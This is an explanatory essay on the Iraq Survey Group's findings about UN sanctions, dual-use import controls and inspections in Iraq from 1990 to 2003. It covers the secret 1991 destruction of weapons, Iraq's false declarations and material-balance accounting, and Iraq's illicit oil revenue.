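# The Iraq Survey Group's findings on whether sanctions and dual-use controls stopped Iraq rebuilding its banned weapons

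## The import controls on Iraq and the group sent to find its weapons

From 1990 to 2003 the United Nations restricted what Iraq could buy and sell abroad. The Security Council first imposed the restrictions to force Iraq out of Kuwait. After the Gulf War of 1991 it kept them to make Iraq give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its long-range missiles. In March 2003 a US-led coalition invaded Iraq. The US government had justified the war largely by arguing that Iraq was defying the UN's disarmament demands. After the invasion it sent the Iraq Survey Group (ISG), a team of soldiers, analysts and former UN inspectors, to find the weapons.

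The ISG found no stockpiles and no revived programmes, but it also found serious gaps in the import controls. Charles Duelfer, who led the second phase of the investigation, described them in the Iraq Survey Group's *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), commonly known as the Duelfer report. (The DCI, or Director of Central Intelligence, was then the head of US intelligence.) He wrote that by around 2000 and 2001, prohibited goods, including rocket engines, were entering Iraq "with virtually no problem".

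Iraq was able to import rocket engines and could presumably have imported other goods, so its restraint can't be explained just by saying that the controls kept goods out. The controls may have stopped a few items that mattered. They may have worked indirectly, by limiting Iraq's money, making it fear discovery or playing on its wish to have sanctions lifted. Or they may have had less to do with Iraq's restraint than their defenders believe.

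### What Iraq could import

Dual-use goods, which have ordinary civilian uses but can also help make weapons, are the hard cases for any import control. Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gave an example in a January 2003 statement, *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq*. The agency had sealed a quantity of Iraq's HMX, a high explosive with a use in nuclear weapons. Iraq later declared that it had supplied some of it to cement plants for mining. That may well have been true, but ElBaradei warned that it would be difficult to verify, and inspectors have little to examine once an explosive has been used. Iraq had many dual-use goods. UNMOVIC (2005), the UN inspection body of the later years, knew of about 7,900 dual-use items at just 109 sites, some 4,780 of them chemical.

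The controls on such goods developed in stages. On 6 August 1990, days after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the UN Security Council's *Resolution 661 (1990)* ordered all states to stop trading with Iraq, except for medical supplies and, in humanitarian circumstances, food. It also set up the 661 Committee, made up of all the Council's members, to supervise the embargo.

The UN Security Council linked sanctions to Iraq's weapons in the ceasefire terms of April 1991. *Resolution 687 (1991)* required Iraq to accept the destruction, under international supervision, of its chemical and biological weapons and of all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. Iraq also had to hand over any material usable in nuclear weapons and accept long-term monitoring. Once the Council agreed that Iraq had done everything required, the ban on buying Iraqi exports would lapse and Iraq would regain its oil income.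 The Council would review the separate ban on selling civilian goods to Iraq every sixty days, in the light of the Iraqi government's general "policies and practices". The ban on supplying arms and anything for the prohibited weapons had no end date.

Relief also depended on a compliance finding, a judgement by an inspector, agency or committee on whether a party is keeping to its obligations. In Iraq's case, the Council itself had to make that judgement. By 1996, in Duelfer's view, the United States "had a lock" on any decision to lift the sanctions.

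Dual-use goods needed the 661 Committee's approval, but the Iraq Survey Group found that until 1996 governments were free to decide what they thought suitable for export to Iraq. In March 1996 the UN Security Council tightened the controls with *Resolution 1051 (1996)*, which required both Iraq and the supplier's government to notify a joint unit of UN and IAEA inspectors of any planned sale of dual-use items on an agreed list. The Council said this was "not a regime for international licensing". The joint unit gathered information, while the 661 Committee continued to decide what Iraq could import.

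The Oil-for-Food programme began at the end of the same year. It let Iraq sell oil, but the proceeds went into a UN-controlled escrow account, which Iraq could use only to buy approved goods. The first oil was shipped on 15 December 1996 and the first food arrived in March 1997, according to the UN Office of the Iraq Programme, which ran the scheme.

The Council made the last big change in May 2002. Officials had previously started from refusal, but now Iraq could import any civilian good unless it appeared on a Goods Review List of items with military uses. Under the procedure in the United Nations' *Security Council Approves List of Revised Sanctions on Iraq* (2002), a supplier's government sent the contract to the UN office, which had ten working days to register it. Experts from UNMOVIC and the IAEA then had ten working days to check for listed items. If they found any, the 661 Committee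 had another ten to approve or refuse them. If the experts or the committee missed their deadline, the sale went ahead. The Arms Control Association's *Oil-for-Food Extended, Goods Review List Revised* reports that the Council lengthened the list in December 2002 at the request of the United States.

UNMOVIC (2006) judged that import and export monitoring had given "a high degree of confidence" that Iraq did not divert dual-use items to banned programmes. This judgement and Duelfer's remark about prohibited goods are largely about different traffic, so they conflict less than they appear to. The monitoring system covered only goods that somebody had notified, which left out smuggled goods. UNMOVIC was also assessing a system it had helped to run, and that system depended on inspectors being in Iraq to see where declared items had ended up.

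### When inspectors were in Iraq

From 1991 until December 1998, a UN special commission, UNSCOM, inspected Iraq's chemical, biological and missile programmes, and the IAEA inspected its nuclear programme. Both left just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days, and Iraq did not let them back. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM with UNMOVIC a year later, but UNMOVIC's inspectors did not start work in Iraq until 27 November 2002.

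For nearly four years, nobody was in Iraq to inspect on the Council's behalf. An IAEA team did visit in January of 2000, 2001 and 2002, but only to check stocks of sealed uranium at the Tuwaitha nuclear site under Iraq's ordinary treaty obligations. ElBaradei said at the time that these visits were no substitute for the wider inspections (IAEA, 2002). Satellite pictures were no substitute either. The IAEA had been confident in 1998 that it had missed no significant part of Iraq's nuclear programme, but while its inspectors were shut out, it could not tell from a distance whether Iraq was still keeping to its nuclear obligations.

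The second round of inspections was short, ending when the inspectors withdrew on 18 March 2003, the day before the invasion began. The Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam* counts more than 900 inspections at more than 500 sites in that round. The inspectors found no chemical or biological weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Iraq had given them access fairly readily but was much less forthcoming about what had happened to its old weapons. ElBaradei had told the Council in January that the agency should be able to give credible assurance about Iraq's nuclear activities within a few more months.

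### How the Iraq Survey Group worked

In September 2002 the Pentagon asked former UNSCOM inspectors how to look for Iraq's weapons, and they recommended an investigation that relied on help from Iraqis. War planners instead sent a military unit, the 75th Expeditionary Task Force, to follow the invading troops and search one suspect site after another. This first American search found no weapons stocks. Duelfer recounts in *Finding the Truth*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, how Washington then decided that it needed an investigative body after all.

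The Iraq Survey Group (ISG), which was sent to find the weapons, was created in May 2003 according to Duelfer's article and in June according to the group's own report. It was led by an American major general, Keith Dayton, included British and Australian members, and worked from a compound at Baghdad airport that contained one of Saddam Hussein's palaces. It had about 1,600 people, including interpreters, drivers, guards, cooks and contractors, but by its own count only about 15 to 20 at any one time were real specialists on Iraq's weapons. Many analysts went home after a couple of months, and only the chaplain served from the beginning until the drafting of the report.

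The Iraq Survey Group gathered evidence from sites, documents and people. It started with a prewar list of over 500 potential weapons sites, including missile plants, factories, laboratories and everything the UN had monitored. A British and an American laboratory tested suspicious materials. The group also kept receiving tips about hidden weapons. According to Duelfer, these almost never proved useful, and many were scams by people hoping for a reward.

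A centre in Qatar with more than 900 staff scanned about 36 million pages of documents. By September 2004 linguists had read and summarised roughly a third of them, the part that looked directly relevant. Around then another 20,000 boxes turned up, roughly doubling the collection. Some of the most exciting documents proved to be forgeries, and nobody established who had made them. The oil ministry's records had survived the war in good order, and the ISG used them to work out how Saddam prioritised his spending when money was short.

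But the ISG's most important sources were the hundreds of Iraqis it interviewed. They included most of the surviving leadership, many of whom the coalition was holding at a detention centre by the airport. Analysts gave some of them written assignments and checked testimony against documents where they could. Vice President Taha Yasin Ramadan began to talk about corruption in the oil contracts after analysts showed him a captured document that described his own role.

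After US forces captured Saddam in December 2003, he spoke to only one person, an Arab-American FBI agent with a background in homicide cases. The agent sat with him for several hours a day over several months. Saddam had nothing to gain from cooperating except a say in how history would see him, since otherwise his lieutenants would tell the story in their own interest. The agent had studied the weapons investigation closely enough to notice when a casual remark touched on it. Duelfer thought the result invaluable, but Saddam's wish to protect his legacy limits its use as evidence of what he had planned.

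### From searching for weapons to studying decisions

The group's aim changed halfway through its work. David Kay, who had inspected Iraqi nuclear sites for the IAEA in 1991, was the first to lead its search for weapons. He followed leads from Iraqi sources, documents and physical remains because he believed that if there were weapons, Iraqis would have to direct the ISG to them. He gave an initial report in September 2003, concluded that there was no stockpile, and left in December.

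Duelfer, a former deputy chairman of UNSCOM, took over the group in January 2004. Because there were no weapons to count, he focused on why Saddam had built, used, hidden and destroyed them at various times, and what Saddam had meant to do next. He set up a new team to study the regime's intentions. The team plotted Iraqi weapons decisions on a fifteen-foot timeline alongside Security Council votes, changes in oil income and other events Saddam would have known about, and met twice a week to debate the pattern. Some analysts found the change hard and kept going back to test the prewar intelligence estimates line by line, although they had been told to work out what had existed in Iraq.

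The new question was more useful for judging whether controls work, because a count of weapons in 2003 would show that Iraq had none but not explain why. It was also harder to answer from the ISG's evidence. Duelfer acknowledged that the interpretation was his own, reached with much help, and not an agreed view of the intelligence agencies.

### The limits of the evidence

Much of the physical evidence was gone before the ISG arrived. The early search parties aimed to remove threats to the troops, and had neither the orders nor the people to guard sites after searching them. Looters followed, and at many places where a plant or laboratory had stood, investigators found only a concrete slab. From about November 2003 the insurgency made it dangerous even to travel to sites, and two American soldiers died protecting an inspection.

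Witnesses had reasons to hold back. Senior detainees expected prosecution and could compare their accounts in the camp. They tended to blame the dead, such as Saddam's son Qusay or his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who had once run the weapons programmes. Scientists who were still free were fairly willing to help at first, but many began to avoid the ISG after American officials said publicly that weapons technicians might stand trial. Even an honest witness might not know much, because the regime compartmentalised its secrets, and many very senior Iraqis had not known before the war whether Iraq had banned weapons.

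The regime put very little in writing about its most important decisions. The Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent*, the chapter on Saddam's aims, found no formal written plan for reviving the weapons programmes and no identifiable group of planners. Saddam's lieutenants told the ISG that they understood his wishes from long association with him and his occasional spoken remarks. Duelfer argued that the lack of documents is not evidence either way, because a regime of that kind would not have produced any.

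He also suggested that "we recognized no evidence" might be more accurate where the ISG wrote that it had found no evidence of something. Most of the leading Iraqi weapons scientists had studied in the West, but nobody in the ISG had studied in Baghdad. Iraqi officials had also spent years learning what inspectors and analysts looked for. When they saw that American planners bombed buildings, they moved the equipment out of them.

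The warning is fair, but it weakens some of the ISG's conclusions more than others. The case that Iraq had no stockpiles is still strong. Somebody has to store and guard a stockpile of chemical shells, and the ISG found no significant stocks after visiting the most likely sites, running dozens of missions on later tips, and searching lakes and rivers with underwater sensors. It could not rule out every possibility, and in September 2004 it had no firm view on whether Iraq had moved weapons material abroad before the war.

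The case about Saddam's plans is weaker. If the absence of documents is not counted as evidence, the finding rests mostly on testimony, much of it from frightened men whose careers had depended on guessing what Saddam wanted. They may have guessed right, but it is hard to say what evidence could have shown they were wrong.

### What it found

The Iraq Survey Group found that Saddam ended the nuclear programme in 1991 and made no concerted effort to restart it, while the expertise behind it decayed. The group judged that Iraq destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons on its own in 1991, and it saw no credible sign of production after that. It also judged that Iraq had abandoned its biological weapons programme by 1996 and appeared to have destroyed its undeclared biological weapons in 1991 and 1992, though the group could not fully document the destruction. It concluded that Iraq probably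 kept no Scud-type missiles after 1991 but went on to design missiles with ranges of 400 to 1,000 kilometres, well past the legal limit, none of which reached production.

The ISG also judged that Saddam wanted to rebuild Iraq's banned programmes (known as reconstitution) once sanctions had ended and the economy had recovered, though probably with a different mix of weapons than before.

### Four ways controls can work

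Controls can hold back a weapons programme in several different ways, so asking only whether they worked is too blunt for this evidence. UNMOVIC, in its later history of Iraq's programmes, separated inspections, which create confidence that a state is not cheating, from trade controls, which restrict what it can get. For Iraq, it helps to divide these further into denial, revenue limits, detection and inducement. The ISG did not organise its findings under these headings, but they include evidence on all four.

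Denial means that a state cannot get a machine or chemical it needs, or gets a worse one late and at a high price. The ISG judged that sanctions curbed Saddam's ability to import weapons, technology and expertise, so the embargo may have denied Iraq some of these even though others got through.

Revenue limits work by denying a state the money to buy from sellers it could otherwise use. Iraq's oil proceeds were held in escrow for this purpose. The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq raised more than $11 billion outside the approved channels, which gives some idea of how far the escrow arrangement failed.

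Detection means making cheating likely to be seen. UN monitoring of dual-use plants did this until the end of 1998, and the ISG judged that it made secret biological work at those plants "complicated and risk laden". Detection became weaker once the inspectors left, though Iraq could never be sure that they would not return.

Iraq's incentive not to pursue banned weapons was the prospect of selling its oil freely again. The ISG thought this mattered a great deal to Saddam, because starting any banned programme would have endangered his progress towards ending sanctions.

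Denial and revenue limits restrict what a government can do, while detection and inducement affect what it chooses to do, and the evidence for each pair is different. If Iraq orders a chemical and customs officers seize the shipment, the purchase fails because of denial. If Iraq has the money and the smugglers but never places the order, denial is a poor explanation, and one has to ask what the government feared or hoped for. These effects are harder to separate in real cases. A buyer who expects a refusal may not bother to ask, and a promise of relief will restrain a government only if it thinks cheating would be discovered.

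Inducement also stops working once the reward has been given. Hardly any senior Iraqi who spoke to the Iraq Survey Group believed that Saddam had given up banned weapons for good.

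## The weapons Iraq destroyed in secret in 1991

In July 1991 Saddam ordered his son-in-law Husayn Kamil, who ran Iraq's arms industry, to destroy large numbers of weapons that Iraq had not declared to the UN. Iraqi security forces did much of the work, with no inspectors present and without keeping adequate records. Destroying the weapons was the more important part of what the Security Council wanted, but the ceasefire terms also called for international supervision, and without it or adequate records Iraq could not prove what it had done. Sanctions continued, and for the next twelve years much of the argument between Iraq and the inspectors was about weapons that no longer existed.

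### The false declarations

The Council gave Iraq only a few weeks to declare its weapons and admit inspectors. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer described the regime's deliberations in *Cheaters Dilemma* (2023), a lecture based on captured Iraqi records and the private papers of Iraqi officials and UN inspectors. The senior weapons scientists advised Kamil to declare everything, because inspectors would be free to go anywhere and could hardly miss programmes with thousands of employees. Kamil decided to admit only what he thought foreign governments already knew. Those governments knew a good deal about Iraq's chemical weapons and missiles, since it had used both against Iran in the 1980–1988 war, but much less about its nuclear and biological programmes.

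In April 1991 Iraq declared part of its chemical and missile programmes and hid its biological and nuclear programmes. As Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading figure in the nuclear programme, was preparing the disclosure to the IAEA, Kamil told him, "Don't write about anything except the activities that are known already." The order appears in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter that uses the regime's recordings to study how Iraq responded to foreign pressure.

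Kamil's plan made some sense if the inspections would be short. Iraqi officials expected them to last months, and Saddam at first expected sanctions to last no more than three years, according to the Iraq Survey Group. Kamil also had the technical documents from all the weapons programmes collected and handed to the security services. Guards loaded some of the nuclear papers into a railway wagon and shuttled it between Baghdad and Hadithah, in western Iraq.

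The cover-up began to fail almost at once. Inspectors led by David Kay found a convoy of trucks leaving a base they had come to inspect, and photographed large equipment on board that had no use outside a nuclear weapons programme. Hans Blix, then head of the IAEA, went to Baghdad and offered Iraqi officials a way out by suggesting that they might have misread the resolution. They told him that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, but soon afterwards admitted that it had had one. Iraq continued to make such admissions when inspectors produced evidence, and American officials came to call this "cheat and retreat".

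### The order to destroy

In the summer of 1991 Iraq still held thousands of undeclared chemical weapons and some biological ones, and the inspectors were proving more capable than the regime had expected. Iraq would face the consequences of another lie if they found the weapons, but declaring them would mean admitting that its April declaration was false. Saddam decided to have the weapons destroyed in secret so that the declaration would become true. His forces burned weapons, blew them up and disposed of chemicals in the ground.

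Iraqi officials began to tell inspectors about the secret destruction in 1992. Several independently gave Braut-Hegghammer's sources the same reason for it. They had feared an attack on the regime if they admitted to having weapons that other countries did not know about. Amir al-Sa'adi, Saddam's scientific adviser, later told the ISG that the decision had hurt Iraq as badly as invading Kuwait.

The loss of records mattered as much as the loss of the weapons. Iraq destroyed many records that could have supported its story and hid others because they contained further admissions. One hidden set covered Iraq's use and destruction of its Scud missile propellant. These records would have helped to settle the missile accounts, but they would also have shown that Iraq had been making its own oxidiser, the chemical that lets rocket fuel burn. Iraq hid them for that reason, according to a CIA review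 quoted in *Sanctions with Inspectors*.

The destruction does not mean that Saddam had stopped wanting such weapons. The Iraq Survey Group found that Iraq hid some missile items until late 1991 to help rebuild the force later. Saddam's secretary recalled him telling scientists that year to preserve their plans in their minds. Two Iraqi scientists said that as late as 1993 Kamil told a large audience of weapons scientists that the programmes would resume and expand once the inspectors had left. Mahdi Obeidi, who had run the work on uranium-enrichment centrifuges, at first thought the concealment was meant to save the programme. By 1993 he thought it had become more of a reaction to foreign pressure, because the inspectors had already stripped Iraq of the machinery.

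Saddam gave up the weapons themselves because inspectors were finding things and a breach of the ceasefire could restart the war. Import controls can have had little to do with his decision, since the weapons were already in Iraq. This is probably the period's clearest example of detection, backed by force, changing what Iraq did. A bad side effect was that the fear of discovery made secret destruction more attractive than handing the weapons over.

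### How the inspectors counted

UNSCOM tried to establish what had happened to Iraq's weapons through a material balance, which works like a set of accounts. Inspectors add up everything a country made or bought and subtract everything they can show it used or destroyed:

unexplained remainder = (production + imports) − (use + verified destruction)

Suppose a country made 1,000 shells, fired 600 and blew up the other 400 in a pit with nobody watching. Years later, inspectors dig up the pit and can identify the fragments of only 250. They count 850 shells as used or destroyed and report 150 as unaccounted for, although the country has none left. The unaccounted-for figure combines any shells that still exist, any destroyed without proof, and all the errors in the other figures. Those errors can be large. If a wartime factory's records overstate an output of 100,000 shells by one per cent,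 the accounts will include 1,000 shells that never existed.

A remainder of zero does not prove disarmament either, because a government can keep weapons and still balance its accounts by understating how many it produced. Inspectors therefore have to check the production figures against import records, interviews and the factories themselves.

Iraq declared that it had filled 157 R-400 bombs with biological agents. The ISG judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 of them, which left up to 25 unaccounted for. The 132 is a minimum, because some bombs can be too thoroughly destroyed or too badly buried to identify. The figure of 157 was also uncertain. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation into the war, UNSCOM had no evidence for the number of R-400 bombs Iraq had filled with biological agent. Although the ISG could not explain the missing bombs, it still thought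 that Iraq had probably destroyed its biological weapons.

Iraq made its account harder to verify by changing it. For years it had said that it filled five missile warheads with anthrax and 16 with botulinum toxin. In 1998, a week after a meeting with UN experts, a senior official said the numbers were the other way round. The new version required enough anthrax to fill more than three times as many warheads, and it contradicted three years of testimony from the people who had filled and destroyed the warheads. The inspectors would have struggled to tell whether it was an honest correction or a new lie.

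Unaccounted-for material is still worth investigating. In 1995 Saddam's advisers were discussing how to account for 17 tons of biological material without admitting to biological weapons, and Iraq had in fact had a biological weapons programme. But a gap in the accounts can't show whether the missing material was kept or destroyed.

The UN's inspectors generally understood this. Braut-Hegghammer found that by 1992 they were privately telling Washington and London that Iraq's banned weapons no longer threatened the region and that the remaining work was essentially accounting. In early 2003 Blix, then head of UNMOVIC, told the Security Council, in remarks quoted by openDemocracy, that the inspectors had not contended in their reports that Iraq still had banned weapons, but had not ruled it out either.

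The burden of proof was on Iraq, and that affected how the inspectors wrote about gaps in its account. The Iraq Inquiry records that where Iraq could not explain missing chemical munitions, UNMOVIC told the Security Council that it "must assume these quantities are now unaccounted for". When inspectors later found a few chemical rocket warheads in a fairly new bunker, Iraq said that it had overlooked them in 1991. UNMOVIC accepted that this was possible, but added that the warheads might be a small part of a larger hidden stock, and that several thousand rockets were still unexplained.

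### Husayn Kamil's defection

By early 1995 UNSCOM had strong evidence that Iraq had made biological weapons, though Iraq still denied it. Saddam's advisers argued about this in meetings that the regime recorded. Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, wanted to admit the programme because France and Russia could not press for an end to sanctions while Iraq's account had such a large gap. Kamil thought a full confession would keep sanctions in place forever. Iraq had hidden the biological weapons in its chemical weapons figures, so admitting to them would reopen all the other files.

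As a compromise, Iraq admitted on 1 July to making biological agent in bulk but denied ever having put it into a weapon. Braut-Hegghammer calls the denial ridiculous, since it is hard to see why else anyone would make so much. Even so, the Security Council seemed to be moving towards sanctions relief that summer.

Then, in August, Kamil fled to Jordan with his brother and their families. His feud with Saddam's son Uday may have been his main reason for leaving. He told UN inspectors and American intelligence officers about biological warheads for Scud missiles, a crash programme to build a nuclear bomb after the invasion of Kuwait, and a secret purchasing network in Europe. Nobody in Baghdad knew how much he would reveal. Within days the head of Iraq's National Monitoring Directorate, which dealt with the inspectors, had compiled a report on the weapons work that Kamil knew about and whether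 Iraq had declared it.

The Iraq Survey Group pieced together what happened to the hidden documents. A colonel was ordered to burn them, and his men burned about a quarter in nearly two days. Then somebody had the idea of blaming Kamil for hiding them. The colonel's convoy drove the remaining boxes by night to a chicken farm that Kamil owned, and other trucks brought aluminium and special steel bought for uranium centrifuges. Rolf Ekeus, the head of UNSCOM, was in Baghdad, about an hour from leaving for Jordan to interview Kamil, when Iraqi officials sent him to the farm. The inspectors noticed pebbles in the dust on top of the boxes, as though somebody had thrown dirt over them.

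Iraq then withdrew its recent biological declaration and admitted to a much larger programme, which had included the Al Hakam plant. According to *Sanctions with Inspectors*, the CIA later judged the handover a genuine attempt to come clean while saving face, and thought that the major concealment operations had ended in 1995. Over the next two years, Iraqi scientists had to sign statements that they had given up their weapons documents, and could be executed for keeping any. Kamil returned to Iraq in February 1996, supposedly after being promised a pardon, and members of his family killed him.

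The boxes also proved that Iraq had been lying for four years, and UNSCOM began to investigate how the regime hid things, which meant demanding access to palaces and security buildings. The new disclosures had gaps too. The Iraq Inquiry noted that Iraq's draft biological declaration of November 1995 had serious deficiencies, and that further talks in January still did not settle how Iraq had filled and destroyed its biological warheads. It is difficult to blame UNSCOM for its suspicion, because an inspector in 1995 had no way of knowing that this was the last big hoard of documents.

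### The VX traces and the Air Force document

In April 1997 UNSCOM took samples from the remains of missile warheads that Iraq had destroyed on its own. Laboratories found chemicals left by the breakdown of nerve agents, particularly VX, one of the most toxic, and in some samples a stabiliser used with VX. American tests in February 1998 confirmed the result, but later tests by French and Swiss laboratories were inconclusive. Iraq had declared that it never filled these warheads with any chemical agent, and it insisted that its attempts to produce VX had failed. It alleged that someone had tampered with the samples sent to the United States.

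According to an account the ISG heard, Kamil ordered his chemical weapons staff to use VX against Shia rebels in March 1991, when the regime was losing control of southern Iraq. They told him there was none, and eventually used sarin, another nerve agent. This suggests that Iraq had no VX ready for use by then, but it doesn't rule out that Iraq had put VX in warheads earlier. The warheads were scrap by the time UNSCOM tested them, so the traces could show that Iraq had lied about its past, but not that it still had VX.

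A second dispute followed in July 1998, when inspectors at the Iraqi Air Force headquarters found a document about the use of chemical munitions in the war with Iran. They wanted it for the material balance, because if Iraq had dropped fewer chemical bombs than it claimed, the difference would add to the weapons it had not accounted for. Iraqi officials first agreed to let them have a copy, then took the document out of the chief inspector's hands. Husam Amin, who ran the National Monitoring Directorate, told the ISG that the leadership feared Iran would use such evidence to claim reparations. He blamed the affair on a lazy brigadier, who had more than an hour to hide the document while the inspectors waited outside and was imprisoned for failing to do so.

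If Amin was right, Iraq held back evidence about its missing chemical bombs for years because it feared a lawsuit. An outsider could easily have thought it was hiding the bombs.

Saddam suspended cooperation with the inspectors on 5 August 1998. Al-Sa'adi said the VX affair had convinced Iraqi officials that nothing they did would be enough. The ISG thought the relationship would probably have broken down whether or not Iraq still had banned weapons.

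### Why Iraq did not come clean

The Iraq Survey Group (ISG) explained the secrecy mainly by Saddam's concern about Iran. He believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved Iraq in the 1980s, and he thought the UN's failure to establish whether Iraq still had banned weapons made Iran more cautious. He worried that complete inspections would show Iran how weak Iraq had become, and the ISG wrote of his "perceived requirement to bluff". On this view, he wanted to disarm enough to have sanctions lifted while leaving his neighbours unsure, and he never found a way to do both.

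There is limited evidence that Saddam was deliberately bluffing about having weapons. Ali Hasan al-Majid, a relative and close adviser, remembered him saying privately that the better part of war was deceiving, but also said that Saddam never discussed deception as a policy. A former minister attributed Saddam's silence to his ego. The ISG reported that after 1998 Iraqi leaders saw Iran as a long-term danger but thought there was little immediate risk of attack. It would therefore have been odd for Saddam to risk war with the United States to deter Iran, though he also thought an American invasion very unlikely.

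Braut-Hegghammer gives another reason for caution. UN inspectors had already suggested to Washington and London in 1992 that Iraq might fear looking weak to Iran, and some of those inspectors were also involved in the postwar investigation. They may have been right both times, but the postwar judgement was not an independent check on the one from 1992.

In *Cheater's Dilemma*, Braut-Hegghammer (2020) argues that Iraq faced a dilemma because further revelations made the lifting of sanctions unlikely, while continued denial also prevented it. A new admission might answer one question, but it also proved an earlier declaration false and gave inspectors reason to reopen subjects they had nearly finished with. *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes the Iraqi nuclear scientist Jafar: "One cover-up led to another, and another". It also gives the example of a filament-winding machine that the inspectors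 seemed to have forgotten about. Admitting to it would only have made them ask what else Iraq was hiding.

Iraq was also hiding crimes, including biological weapons tests on political prisoners, and senior officials talked among themselves about the Nuremberg trials. The security services had carried out much of the 1991 destruction, so a convincing account of it would have exposed them. In early 2002 the regime considered publishing its old weapons declarations in newspapers to answer American and British accusations. Officials objected that this would expose former suppliers, give away details of Iraq's missiles and violate non-proliferation treaties, but none objected that it would reveal an active programme.

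Braut-Hegghammer also argues that Saddam had less control over his subordinates than outsiders assumed. When he decided to cooperate more fully, ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe the order was genuine. Some people kept valuable documents and centrifuge designs, in a few cases buried in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. Senior officials did not always believe Saddam when he told them Iraq had no weapons. So even if he had sincerely ordered his subordinates to disclose everything, the disclosure might have been incomplete.

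*Sanctions with Inspectors* accepts much of this but puts more of the blame on the United States. It argues that pressure works only if the target believes that giving way will end it, and that Iraq's leaders gradually stopped believing this. In a recording from August 1991, Saddam complains that he has given up everything and received not even a piece of bread in return. He was exaggerating, as Iraq was still hiding missile parts. In March 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met its weapons obligations. Saddam told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. The chapter admits that its theory does not explain why he let the inspectors return in 2002, when he had even less reason to expect a reward.

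The chapter finds no new evidence that Saddam was bluffing Iran and rejects the idea. Shortly before the bombing in December 1998, Saddam was worried that even his own comrades might think Iraq was hiding weapons, and he told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw."

Steve Coll's *The Achilles Trap* (2024) also draws on the captured records, which include Saddam's tapes of his own meetings, according to War on the Rocks. In a passage quoted by the Washington Examiner, Coll argues that Saddam assumed after 1991 that the CIA knew he had no banned weapons. Saddam therefore did not think the American and British accusations were sincere. If so, he had little reason to go to great trouble to prove his innocence, and he could not have been bluffing the Americans. He could still have hoped to mislead Iran, so Coll's point does not entirely rule out the ISG's explanation. Duelfer welcomed the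 book in *Book Review* as the one he had hoped for since he finished with the ISG.

A government that was bluffing would have wanted other countries to suspect that it had weapons. Iraq denied having them, threatened its scientists with death for keeping documents, and before the 2002 inspections told its staff never to use the words "nerve gas" in any communication. These actions fit a fear of being accused better than they fit a bluff. The regime's records of its private meetings also contain long discussions about what to hide and what to admit, but no plan to bluff Iran. The lack of a plan would be weaker evidence if the leadership had left no such records.

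Fear of punishment and distrust of the United States therefore seem to explain most of what Iraq did after 1991, though the hope of rebuilding the programmes mattered more at the beginning than later. Saddam may well have been glad that Iran was unsure whether Iraq still had banned weapons, and this may have made him less willing to give inspectors full access. But the evidence that he created this uncertainty on purpose is weak.

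The distrust outlasted the regime. After the invasion, American interrogators brought in a former inspector to go through the old material balance questions with captured Iraqi scientists. The scientists were surprised, because they had always assumed the questions were a ruse.

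## Oil money, front companies and imported missile engines

Once Iraq had destroyed its old weapons, it could get new ones only by building them, which would have required foreign machinery, parts and chemicals. In the first half of the 1990s, the UN's limits on Iraq's imports and oil income badly hampered its illicit purchases. From about 1997, Iraq found ways around both limits, usually with help from a neighbouring government.

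### Where the money came from

The Iraq Survey Group estimated that Iraq earned $10.9 billion outside UN control between August 1990 and March 2003. The group relied heavily on the accounts of the State Oil Marketing Organization (SOMO), the state monopoly that sold Iraq's crude oil. SOMO had kept detailed records of its illegal sales as well as its legal ones.

Iraq earned about $8 billion from the trade protocols, its direct trade agreements with Jordan, Syria, Turkey and Egypt. It sold these countries oil, usually at a discount, and they paid mostly in credit that Iraq could spend on goods bought in or through their territory. Jordan provided $4.4 billion, Syria $2.8 billion, Turkey $710 million and Egypt $33 million.

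Jordan had been buying Iraqi oil under such an agreement since 1983, and this trade kept Saddam's government solvent until Oil-for-Food began. In May 1991 the 661 Committee "took note" of the trade, neither approving nor condemning it, because Jordan depended on Iraqi oil. Syria became the largest illicit customer after reaching its own agreement with Iraq in 2000. It paid about $6 a barrel less than the UN-authorised price for Iraqi crude, used that oil at home and exported its own at the market price.

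From June 2000 Iraq also took money systematically from the Oil-for-Food programme. The UN paid companies for the approved goods they sent to Iraq, and Iraqi ministries told those companies to raise their prices by about 10 per cent and hand over the difference. In Jordan the supplier often deposited the extra 10 per cent in advance as a performance bond, which a seller normally gets back after delivering the goods. When the UN paid the supplier, the bank sent the bond to Iraq instead. The money passed through accounts in false names, which Iraqi officials emptied every day. The ISG estimated that these kickbacks totalled $1.512 billion.

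Iraq collected another $228.6 million from the buyers of its legal oil by demanding a secret surcharge on each barrel. Saddam had wanted 50 cents, but his advisers warned that buyers would not pay it, and SOMO began with 10 cents in September 2000. In 2001 it raised the charge to 25 cents, or 35 cents for oil going to the United States. Buyers could afford this only if the official price was low, so SOMO's sales staff had instructions to get the lowest price they could. Some buyers paid in cash at Iraqi embassies, most often in Moscow. The remaining $1.2 billion came from private traders, who took the oil out by truck and in small ships.

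The key findings at the start of the Duelfer report's finance chapter, *Regime Finance and Procurement*, give some different figures.

| Source of income | Detailed account | Key findings |
|---|---|---|
| Trade protocols | $8 billion | over $7.5 billion |
| Kickbacks | $1.512 billion | $2 billion ("kickbacks or surcharges") |
| Surcharges | $228.6 million | $230 million ("other" surcharges) |
| Private oil sales | $1.2 billion | $990 million |
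| Total | $10.9 billion | more than $11 billion |

The gap in private sales arises because SOMO's records of these sales, which total about $990 million, begin in 1998, while the detailed account adds an estimated $210 million for 1991 to 1997. The $2 billion is harder to explain, since kickbacks and surcharges together come to only about $1.74 billion in the detailed account. The items in the key findings also add up to roughly $10.7 billion, a little less than the total given beside them, but none of these discrepancies changes the overall picture.

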